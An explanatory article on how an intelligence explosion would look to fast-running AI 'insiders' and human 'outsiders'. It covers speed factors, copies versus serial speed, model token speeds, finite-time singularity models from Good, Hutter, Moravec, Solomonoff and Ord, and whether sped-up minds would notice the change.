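# What an intelligence explosion would look like to observers running at different speeds

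## What does it mean for observers to run at different speeds?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical series of AI systems, each of which builds a more capable successor, so that capability rises at an increasing pace. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. Many people have since disputed this, as Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which examines whether gains in thinking ability lead to further gains.

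*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer definition based on calendar time: an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that fits years of advances into months or less. Those months would seem very long to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter distinguished two kinds of observer. An insider is a fast-running software mind that takes part in the explosion, and an outsider is a human who watches at ordinary speed. Hutter suspected that insiders might notice nothing if their whole world sped up with them, and that outsiders might soon see only noise. He therefore asked, "If neither insiders nor outsiders experience an intelligence explosion, has one actually happened?" To make progress on this question, we need to express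 the same growth in both insiders' and outsiders' time.

### Clock time and subjective time

A mind's speed factor is the number of times faster than a human it runs. At a speed factor of 1,000, it does 1,000 hours of thinking in one hour. Clock time is what ordinary clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time counts the thinking that a mind does:

subjective time = clock time × speed factor

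Subjective time here is a count of work done, like the engine hours in a ship's log. The term implies nothing about consciousness and applies equally to a program that feels nothing.

A doubling time, meaning how long a growing quantity takes to double, converts in the same way. Multiplying the clock figure by the speed factor gives the subjective figure, and dividing the subjective figure by the speed factor gives the clock figure. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software advances alone double the efficiency of AI training roughly every 4.5 months. A mind with a speed factor of 10 would do 45 months of thinking between doublings. Efficiency would grow more than sixfold in a calendar year, but about 20 percent in a year as that mind experiences it.

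Multiplying by the speed factor works only while that factor stays constant. If the minds speed up between doublings, one has to convert each interval using its own speed factor and add the results. Growth that is steady on one clock can then be explosive on the other.

### Speed, copies and quality

People mean different things when they call an AI system "faster". They may mean serial speed, where the same mind has the same thoughts in less time. They may mean that more copies are at work, which raises the group's output without speeding up any member. Or they may mean that the system thinks better, so that it needs ten steps where another needs a hundred, or finds an answer the other would never reach.

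Only serial speed changes the speed factor. A thousand copies running at human speed each experience one day per calendar day. Hutter illustrates this with a virtual society that receives extra computing power. The society can use it to run everything faster or to add inhabitants, but adding inhabitants doesn't speed up any individual.

Economic models of an intelligence explosion often describe a growing number of AI copies. Many of these models track the computational efficiency of AI, or how much work a given stock of chips can do. Total AI labour is the stock of chips multiplied by that efficiency, so the feedback loop keeps enlarging the workforce without making its members any cleverer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says that such a model describes "a labour explosion" and that the intelligence explosion proper still has to be modelled. Ord still considers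 the model useful as a lower bound, since an AI workforce could always put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent.

Quality is the hardest of these to define. Good already distinguished it from speed in a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, giving machines the advantage in "speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination. Hutter observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But many AI algorithms give better answers the longer they run, so a faster machine will also look more intelligent under a deadline.

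### One fast mind against a thousand copies

Suppose one mind runs at 1,000 times human speed for a day, while 1,000 copies of it run at human speed for the same day. Both produce 1,000 days of thinking, or about two years and nine months. Whether they make equal progress on a task depends on how much of it has to be done in order.

Let *W* be the total thinking time a task needs at human speed, and let *C* be the thinking time in its longest chain of steps where each step needs the result of the one before. A single mind with speed factor *s* finishes in *W*/*s*. *N* copies at human speed need at least *W*/*N*, and at least *C* however large *N* is. Suppose *s* and *N* are both 1,000. If the task is to read 1,000 unrelated case files that take a day each, *C* is one day, and the fast mind and the copies both finish in one day. If the task is a proof in 100 steps, each of which takes a day's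 thought and depends on the step before, the fast mind needs 2.4 hours, while the copies need 100 days and most of them have nothing to do.

A fast mind can do the work of the thousand copies by taking their jobs in turn, but the copies cannot imitate the fast mind. The fast mind also remembers on its 900th day what it learned on its first, whereas each copy has only one day's experience and must spend part of that day sharing what it learned with the others.

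Research is full of chains of this kind, and Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models ignore them. Those models let any increase in the number of researchers speed progress up, without limit. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, offers a robot factory as a counterexample. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because people have to find each improvement, install it and test it, and several rounds of this must follow one another. Copies also repeat each other's work, and a second copy of a blueprint is worth nothing. (Raw speed would not rescue the factory entirely, since a fast mind still has to wait for the robots during the test.)

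Running more copies can help when the copies differ. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of a present-day model largely share the same biases, which Trammell considers a severe limitation, but one that developers could eventually train away. On some problems, neither speed nor numbers may make up for quality. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a very large number of mediocre researchers might fail to replace one genius.

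One could measure how far running more copies of AI researchers can substitute for running them faster. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period, and noting the team size at which extra agents begin to duplicate work. Trammell says almost nobody has studied this.

### How fast are current models?

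Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In October 2025, Epoch AI proposed a human rate for comparison. It assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is 8.3 tokens a second. The table compares this rate with model speeds from late October 2026, taken from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, and with the speed of a fast service described in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

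| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking | 8.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 90 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 200 |

On this measure, the strongest models in October had a speed factor of about 10. However, tokens are a poor measure of progress on a task. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, while the person's hour is equivalent to only 30,000. At 80 tokens a second, the model would need between 21 minutes and three and a half hours, for a speed factor between 3 and 0.3. This is a rough figure because it combines token counts from 2025 with speeds from 2026. Chan and colleagues used a test on AI research tasks to estimate that a researcher's eight-hour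 day is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens. At 80 tokens a second, that gives a speed factor of nearly 5, but they allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

Models that generate text quickly also don't always finish tasks quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also succeeds more often. By late November, Artificial Analysis was listing minutes per task on its own index. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, led with 65 points and took 41.5 minutes per task. Solar Pro 4, which had generated a fast 100 tokens a second in the October table, took 63.5 minutes and scored 14.

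Even a single model can run at different speeds. In October, according to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 took under 5 seconds to start its answer at low effort and almost 11 minutes at maximum effort, although it generated tokens slightly faster at maximum effort. It scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Hardware also affects speed. Early in 2026 OpenAI offered a coding model at more than 1,000 tokens a second, 15 times the usual rate, but the software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out that it was a different and noticeably weaker model. Ultrafast mode, which OpenAI previewed in August, uses Cerebras chips to run GPT-5.6 Sol itself up to 14 times faster. This is an uncommon case in which only serial speed changes.

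A speed factor would suit an emulated brain, since all its parts could be sped up together, but it suits language models badly because their advantage varies so much from task to task. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would imply. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, so it has no speed factor for those tasks. Some steps also depend on processes that do not speed up along with the model. For example, a training run can take three months or more, whether a person or a model is waiting for it.

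AI companies can run many copies of their models at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware to run the equivalent of about 7 million human workers on the tasks its models could do in 2025 (with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million). Chan and colleagues estimate 2 million to 200 million, assuming expert-level AI researchers that cost no more to run than current systems. Together with a speed factor of 10 or less, these numbers suggest that an intelligence explosion built on present technology would begin with a huge number of moderately fast minds. Nobody has yet built the kind of mind imagined in thought experiments, which runs at 1,000 or a million times human speed.

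### Insiders, outsiders and employees

Hutter uses only two observers, an insider and an outsider. The insider has a high speed factor and takes part in the work. It can count its own subjective time, but it needs an outside clock to compare that count with calendar time. The outsider has a speed factor of 1 and sees the products, published results, prices and news that reach the public.

Researchers at AI companies today are an intermediate case. They think at ordinary speed, like the outsider, but work inside the process, setting tasks for the AI systems and seeing internal results before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading companies hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some hand over all their coding. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in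 March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Such an employee gets more copies of an agent before getting faster ones. OpenAI found that by June 2026, staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day, spread over several agents at once, which is equivalent to at least two and a half agents working around the clock. Higher serial speed shortens the wait for each result. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, but with Ultrafast mode they have begun to fit several such rounds into one working day. Their own speed factor is still 1, so they have less time to think about the results of each round.

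## How can growth be steady by one clock and explosive by another?

For decades, the chip industry doubled the power of its processors about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The engineers behind it were people, and they thought no faster at the end than at the beginning. Suppose that they had been programs running on the chips they designed. Their first doubling would take two years. They would then run twice as fast, so they would do the next two years' work in one calendar year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on. The intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into four years:

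2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

This is a speed explosion, a rapid rise in how fast minds run, whether or not they become more capable in other ways. The argument appears in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay Yudkowsky announced on a mailing list in November 1996. In 2013 he restated it with a doubling time of 18 months, which puts the end at 36 months. He called this a naive extrapolation and did not expect the numbers to hold, but he thought it hinted at something important about researchers who can speed themselves up.

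### The same history on two clocks

Let *s* be the speed factor, *T* subjective time, *t* clock time, and *D* the subjective time that each doubling takes. On the insiders' own clock, speed grows as an ordinary exponential:

*s* = 2^(*T*/*D*)

In a short stretch of clock time d*t*, the insiders do *s* times as much thinking, so d*T* = *s* d*t*, or d*t* = d*T*/*s*. Adding up the clock time behind all their thinking so far gives

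*t* = (*D*/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*D*))

where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. As *T* grows without limit, *t* approaches *D*/ln 2, which is about 2.9 years if *D* is two years. Solving for speed on the outside clock gives

*s*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t* ln 2/*D*)

The denominator of this fraction reaches zero at *t* = *D*/ln 2, so if the equation held throughout, speed would pass every finite level before that time. This is called a finite-time singularity.

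The stepwise version ends later, at four years, because the insiders finish a whole doubling before they move to faster machines, so they do all of the first two years' work at speed 1. In the continuous version they benefit from each small gain as soon as they make it. The first doubling therefore takes 1.44 years of clock time instead of two, and every later doubling is shorter than its stepwise counterpart in the same proportion. Insiders who upgraded twelve times per doubling would reach the end in 2.97 years.

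| Doublings so far | Speed factor | Insider's clock | Outsider's clock, stepwise | Outsider's clock, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 1.44 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 3 years | 2.16 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 3.5 years | 2.52 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 years | 3.88 years | 2.80 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 34 hours before the end | 25 hours before the end |
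| 20 | about 1 million | 40 years | 2 minutes before the end | 87 seconds before the end |
| Without limit | Without limit | No end | 4 years | 2.89 years |

An insider who worked for 40 subjective years would record 20 doublings of speed, one every two years, which is a steady rise of 41 percent a year. In the stepwise version, an outsider would see the last ten of those doublings happen within 34 hours. Both records would contain the same events in the same order, but the blow-up has a definite date on the outsider's calendar and is infinitely far in the future on the insider's.

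Real processes stop following such curves before the curves reach infinity. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same shape, a hyperbola, to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written a month before that date, discusses this fit and notes that the population was still finite.

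### More researchers instead of faster ones

Later writers, including Ord, credit the sequence of two years, one year and six months to Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, but his own account was rather different. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. The feedback came from the growing number of machine researchers. He argued that once they equalled the human computer science community, the halving time would itself halve, to two years.

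Solomonoff let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. He let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *R* the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, where *A* = (ln 2)/4

The first equation describes buying researchers, and the second describes researchers making computing cheaper. Combining them gives d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2, and the squared term drives *c* to infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human research community, *c* becomes infinite in between four and five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he still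 thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

Nobody in these equations thinks faster. A machine researcher in Solomonoff's community would live through the same 11 years as everyone else, and would see the same explosion. Clocks come apart only if some of the new computing power goes into serial speed. (In an afterthought, Solomonoff did argue for concentrating it, on the grounds that one large machine would achieve far more than the same capacity split among separate minds.)

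### How little acceleration is enough

The clock time the insiders take to reach subjective time *T* is the sum of all the small pieces d*T*/*s*, where *s* is their speed. The outsider sees a blow-up if that sum stays finite as *T* grows without limit. This happens even if speed rises as the square of subjective time, which is slower growth than doubling at regular intervals on the insiders' own clock. If speed rises only in proportion to subjective time, the sum grows without limit and the outsider sees an ordinary exponential.

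The roboticist Hans Moravec found this threshold by experimenting with equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He let computers add to the world's knowledge, *W*, at a rate proportional to their speed, *V*, so that *W* serves as subjective time. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when a better sorting method and a better circuit each double what a machine can do. *V* then grows exponentially with *W*, which produces a singularity. Moravec considered this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger store takes more computing to search. He tried weaker relations, down to *V* = *W*², and was surprised to find that they still produced a singularity. It disappeared when he set *V* equal to *W*.

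The same threshold follows from a standard equation that Ord takes as his starting point:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is some measure of capability and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is 1/2, *A* grows as the square of time, and for any *r* above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date. Now let *A* be the speed *s* of the minds doing the research. In time *T* on their own clock, d*s*/d*T* = *ks*^*p* for some exponent *p*. Since d*T* = *s* d*t*, where *t* is time on the outside clock, d*s*/d*t* = *ks*^(*p*+1), so the exponent is higher by 1 on the outside clock.

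The Moore's law argument has *p* = 1 for the insider and *r* = 2 for the outsider. But any *p* above zero is enough for a blow-up outside, and when *p* is between 0 and 1, insiders see slower than exponential growth, with each doubling taking longer than the last. For example, if speed rises as the square of subjective time, the next doubling takes about four more years after ten subjective years, and 41 more after a hundred.

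Moravec also considered a mixed case, in which people keep working at a steady pace and machines gradually overtake them. If computer speed initially doubles every two years, then in his solution the machines contribute as much as the people two years before the blow-up. At that point, computers are twice as fast as they would have been under the old trend, and three and a half months before the blow-up they are about ten times as fast.

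In 1999, on the same mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney objected to Moravec's equations. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because he expected diminishing returns and growing losses from coordinating so many computers and people.

### When each doubling takes more work

The stepwise argument can also include diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of speed takes *g* times as much research as the one before. The insiders' doubling times are then 2 years, 2*g* years, 2*g*² years and so on. Because the insiders' speed doubles at every step, the outsider measures 2 years for the first doubling but shorter times than the insiders for the later ones, 2(*g*/2) years, 2(*g*/2)² years and so on.

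| Research needed for each doubling | Insider's doubling times (years) | Outsider's doubling times (years) | On the outsider's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Blow-up at 4 years |
| Rises by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Blow-up at 8 years |
| Doubles each time | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Steady exponential |
| Triples each time | 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |

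The original argument assumes the first row. The futurist Ray Kurzweil defended something like the third. Yudkowsky had asked him why his chart showed Moore's law continuing at its old pace even after computers became a billion times as powerful as a brain. Answering on the spot in 2001, Kurzweil seemed to say that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds improving them got better. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. If difficulty rose more slowly, chips would improve faster than the old trend.

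The history of Moore's law offers some evidence about which row is right. According to Yudkowsky, Intel invested exponentially more money and researcher-hours in successive generations of processors, but computing power doubled in less time than the investment did. The research needed per doubling therefore rose, but by less than a factor of two. That puts Moore's law between the first and third rows, a range in which the outsider sees a blow-up.

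However, those figures count all the operations a chip performs in a second. The trend in serial processor speed is more relevant to the argument, and it broke down in 2004. Chips have since improved largely by doing more operations at once, which speeds up a mind only to the extent that its thinking can be split into parts that run in parallel.

Researchers who model AI software instead of chips express diminishing returns with two numbers. λ describes how progress responds to more researchers working at the same time, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research and their number grows with the efficiency of the software, the exponent *r* in Ord's equation is 1 + λ − β. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which make *r* about 1.39. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, it becomes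 infinite in the equation after about 17 months. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast.

The result depends heavily on λ. Ord treats λ as at most 1, since doubling the number of researchers usually yields less than twice the progress. If λ were 1 and β were unchanged, *r* would be 0.99 and there would be no singularity.

### Growth without a singularity

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that growth blows up with any exponent above 1, though later as the exponent falls. With the same initial growth rate, the blow-up takes a hundred times as long for an exponent of 1.01 as for an exponent of 2. When Moravec multiplied *A* by a factor that grows like its logarithm, instead of raising it to a power, growth was faster than any exponential but did not blow up at any finite date. With the logarithmic factor squared, it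 did.

This intermediate kind of growth is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil's appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* derives it differently, by assuming that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed multiplied by the resources devoted to computing, and that those resources grow exponentially. Knowledge then accelerates forever without ever becoming infinite.

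In equations like Moravec's, only a narrow range of cases gives this result. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it becomes the normal case once we account for the time feedback takes. In a smooth equation, each tiny gain feeds back instantly, but an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. He compares the loop to the squeal of feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of about that length.

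Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th loop (in clock time) and Δ*A*ₙ the capability gained in it. Ord proves that *A* has a finite-time singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the generation times have an infinite total, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, capability *A* stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many loops. But if the generation times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many loops finish by a fixed date, and *A* passes every level before then.

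Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. Generation times that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite total, so no singularity follows even if every loop multiplies capability by a huge and growing factor. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, the total is finite, and gains as small as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough to produce a singularity. The stepwise Moore's law argument easily meets both conditions because its generation times add up to four years and its gains keep doubling.

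A lower limit on generation time rules out the singularity. If no loop can take less than three months, at most 40 loops fit into ten years. Ord thinks some such limit is very likely. The loops that could improve AI range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The fastest loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too.

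Growth can still be enormous if the loops in the stepwise argument can't get shorter than three months. The loops then take 24 months, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on. If each loop still doubles speed, speed grows sixteenfold a year once the loops reach three months. After ten years it has risen by a factor of about 500 million, compared with 32 under the ordinary Moore's law. Ord expects a similar pattern in an intelligence explosion, in which growth accelerates while the generation time falls, settles into a much faster exponential, and later levels off.

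Growth can even keep accelerating with a constant generation time if each loop brings larger gains than the last. Suppose every loop takes a year, with one doubling in the first year, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. The doubling time then halves every year. After five years, capability has grown about two billion times, but it is finite on every date. This is why Ord insists on measuring generation time separately from doubling time. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero means that growth is faster than exponential, but not necessarily that it is heading for a singularity.

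Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a smooth equation in which improvements take effect after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, replaces the blow-up with double-exponential growth. At the central estimates above, the logarithm of capability eventually grows by about 39 percent in each delay period. Making improvements arrive at random times makes the date of the blow-up uncertain, but doesn't change whether one happens.

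Ord's theorem has more bearing on whether growth can reach infinity than on what would happen in the real world. If the shortest possible loop took a day, a smooth curve with a singularity might describe events very well until the last few weeks before the singularity. By the time the curve failed, capability might already be far above today's level.

### What has to speed up

The two-clock argument also assumes that every part of the loop speeds up, including the researchers themselves and not just their tools. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future. He thought it would be a mistake to expect Moore's law to then run ten times faster, with a doubling every 1.8 months. The engineers would get their simulations back sooner, but they would still think at human speed.

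Even if the researchers do speed up, a new chip still has to go through a factory, and fixed physical delays like this set a minimum time for each generation. The opposite extreme is the view that Moore's law would continue at its old pace. Yudkowsky replied to that view by imagining minds that run a million times as fast as people. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he found it hard to believe that it would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of hardware.

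How much faster it would go depends on how much of that year and a half is thinking. Even a modest speedup would matter a great deal to outsiders. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each calendar year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

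## Would sped-up minds notice that they had been sped up?

The insiders in the Moore's law example record one doubling of speed every two years on their own clock, whether their speed factor is 2 or a million. To do so, they must be able to measure how fast they run, and Hutter doubted that they could. He imagined a virtual world, like an online game whose characters are simulated human brains, running on a computer that keeps gaining power. He argued that if the extra power speeds up the characters and their surroundings alike, the characters "would actually not be able to recognize this".

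Suppose one of them boils a virtual egg. It takes four minutes by the kitchen clock, and she reads three pages while she waits. If the computer then runs twice as fast, the egg, the clock and her reading all go twice as fast. The egg still takes four minutes and three pages, and nothing else in the kitchen gives the change away. This conclusion depends on four premises:

- Minds and their surroundings speed up by the same factor.
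- The inhabitants cannot consult a clock that keeps its old pace.
- Only speed changes, so nobody thinks better than before.
- Subjective time follows processing speed, so a mind running twice as fast lives through twice as much in an hour of clock time.

Hutter states the conditions about surroundings and clocks himself. The other two are implicit in the example.

### Where the extra computing power goes

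The result changes if the computer's power is used for something else. Hutter first considered a virtual world whose computing power never grows. He expected new inventions, fashions and art, and perhaps sudden upheavals, but he thought an intelligence explosion was implausible even if the inhabitants improved their algorithms. Some later models contradict this, including the illustration by Li and colleagues, in which better software is enough for a blow-up.

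If extra power goes into adding inhabitants, the society makes more inventions per hour. One could regard it as a single organism whose intelligence explodes while its members stay the same, though Hutter wasn't sure that its intelligence would explode. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than ants, but he saw no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good it is. The members would almost certainly notice the change. Their clocks would still run at the same rate as those outside, so they would see the population rise and inventions arrive faster, much as people today can see economic growth in statistics.

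If a mind speeds up by a factor of *m* and its surroundings by a factor of *e*, then for each hour of its own thinking, the mind sees *e*/*m* times as much happen around it as before. When both speed up equally, the ratio is 1 and the mind sees no difference.

If only the mind speeds up tenfold, the ratio falls to 1/10. Hutter describes such a mind as deprived of information but more reflective, because it has longer to think about each observation. Its decisions should improve, up to a limit set by how little information it has. If only the surroundings speed up tenfold, the ratio rises to 10. More information then arrives before each decision, and the mind has less time to digest it, as if slow colleagues had suddenly started to answer at once. The mind would notice a change in both cases, but it couldn't tell from the ratio alone whether it had sped up or the world had slowed down.

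### A window on the outside world

Hutter made an exception for virtual worlds with a window on the real one. The inhabitants would see everything outside slow down, and the people there would seem slower but no less clever. To inhabitants running 1,000 times faster, a half-hour news broadcast would seem to last about three weeks. If their speed kept rising as it does in the Moore's law example, they would see a clock outside approach the date of the singularity but never reach it.

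He compared this to an astronaut falling into a black hole, but with the roles of insider and outsider reversed. The astronaut crosses the edge and reaches the centre in a finite time on her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never sees her cross. In a speed explosion, the insider is like the distant observer and has endless time to watch the outside world come to a halt. The outsider is like the astronaut and reaches the fatal date after a few ordinary years.

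The comparison also shows a weakness in the premise about clocks. Near a black hole, gravity slows everything in the same place equally, so the astronaut's watch agrees with her pulse and she can't use it to detect the change. Faster computing has no such effect on the matter around it. The quartz crystal in a server's clock vibrates at the same rate however much computing the processor does, so a software mind that can read the clock has a steady reference. To keep the mind from noticing that it had been sped up, somebody would have to withhold or falsify that reading.

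### Feeling a change and working it out

An insider might feel nothing unusual and still have excellent evidence that it had sped up. Similarly, people can't feel the Earth travelling around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, but astronomers worked out that it does.

The simplest way for a mind to tell whether it has been sped up is to count the steps of its own thinking between two readings of an outside clock. If it takes 3 million steps a second on Monday and 6 million on Friday, it has doubled its speed, provided a step is the same amount of thought on both days. Many outside signals could serve as the clock. For example, a lamp on mains electricity may flicker about 100 times a second, which is too fast for people to see. Through a fast enough camera, a mind with a speed factor of 1,000 would see one flash every ten seconds of its own time.

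Insiders could also learn something from each other if they did not all speed up equally. *Simulating space and time* (2010), a speculative physics paper that treats the universe as a computation, uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as an illustration. If someone moves a game from a computer that takes twenty minutes to run it to one that takes two seconds, the same events happen in the same order, and no time goes missing inside the game. But if parts of a simulated world run at different rates, their inhabitants can compare notes and discover the difference.

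Hutter expected a realistic virtual world to contain faster and slower minds, but still maintained that its inhabitants might not be able to observe an intelligence explosion. He didn't explain why comparing fast minds with slow ones wouldn't reveal it. Sped-up minds could also notice longer delays when communicating over a distance. Light takes at least 37 milliseconds to travel from London to New York and back, so two minds in those cities running 1,000 times faster would wait at least 37 subjective seconds for a reply that used to seem immediate.

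Stored records can reveal a speedup only if they mention something that did not speed up. Suppose a diary shows that an earlier generation took 40 days of its own time to prove a theorem. A later generation of equal ability will also take 40 days of its own time, so the comparison won't show that it runs faster. If the diary also gives the outside date of each entry, the reader will see that the entries get closer together on the calendar. Meeting a mind from the earlier generation has the same limitation. An archived mind woken on today's hardware would run as fast as everyone else, and would seem slow only if it ran on its original hardware.

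Insiders who drive an intelligence explosion have more direct evidence that they have sped up, because they design the machines. In Hutter's own scenario, they supply the blueprints for each new generation of computers. A mind that designs a processor twice as fast as the last one and then moves onto it knows that it has sped up, even if it feels no different. His argument therefore applies much better to bystanders in a sealed virtual world than to the researchers causing the speed-up.

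### When thinking gets better as well as faster

In an intelligence explosion, capability rises along with speed, so each generation can do things that the one before could not. Insiders could detect this without a clock by giving an archived predecessor and its successor the same problems and the same number of thinking steps, which cancels any difference in speed. Chess programmers do something similar when they play a new version of a program against an old one. The premise that only speed changes therefore leaves out the change that insiders could most easily test for.

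Such tests might eventually stop showing a difference because, as Hutter suggested, intelligence may have an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, a player with a perfect strategy cannot improve. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far too much computing. Hutter prefers to define intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, the best possible agent is AIXI, which no real computer can run but other agents might approach. Minds close to the limit would differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

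He doubted that humans are anywhere near this limit, although he could not rule it out. If he is right, an explosion that began at human level would have a lot of room for gains that insiders could measure. Even near the limit, he noted, a tiny advantage might decide which minds survive, as a split second can decide a race, so insiders would have good reason to look for one.

### Does a faster mind live through more time?

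If subjective time is just the amount of thinking done, then a mind that does ten hours' thinking in one hour has, by definition, gone through ten subjective hours. Whether that hour would also feel like ten hours is a question for philosophers.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a bioethics thesis published on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a functionalist argument that a mind's experience speeds up or slows down with its processing. (Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what it does, not on what it is made of.) Suppose that a computer simulates a conscious brain, and that you talk to it. The argument assumes only that the mind's experience of hearing and answering goes with the brain processes that do the hearing and answering. If the simulation were slowed down but experience kept its old pace, the mind would experience talking to you before you had spoken. If the simulation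 were sped up instead, the mind would answer you before it experienced the conversation. The thesis calls this kind of mismatch "jet lagged" and considers it absurd.

One could resist the argument by denying that a computer could be conscious, but the thesis argues that it works equally well for an ordinary brain under a slow-motion spell. One could also suppose that our sense of time depends on some process that nothing can speed up or slow down. According to the thesis, it is hard to think of a plausible candidate that isn't proposed merely to block the argument. Physical limits such as the speed of light might cap how fast a mind can run, but they would not stop it from running more slowly.

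This argument shows that experience keeps pace with processing, but it doesn't give a unit for measuring the amount of experience. Lee (2013), in the draft paper *Subjective Duration*, argues that there is no such unit. Lee imagines that your brain runs at twice its normal rate during an hour of pain. Most people would expect this to be like two hours of pain, which assumes that every stretch of experience has its own felt length. But if the mind had a single measure of duration, changing it would lengthen everything experienced at that moment, and experiments suggest that this doesn't happen. An unexpected sound can seem to last longer than it does without making a light seem to flicker more slowly at the same moment. In Lee's view, the nearest thing to felt length is how long an experience seems, afterwards, to have lasted.

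Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, asks whether a pain is worse for feeling longer, and separates the feeling from mere belief. Someone who has six minutes of pain and believes it was five has still had six minutes. The paper considers two theories of what the feeling consists in:

- On the cognitivist theory, time seems to slow down when we notice that our thoughts are running fast compared with events around us. It explains why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took seconds.
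- On the frame-rate theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them.

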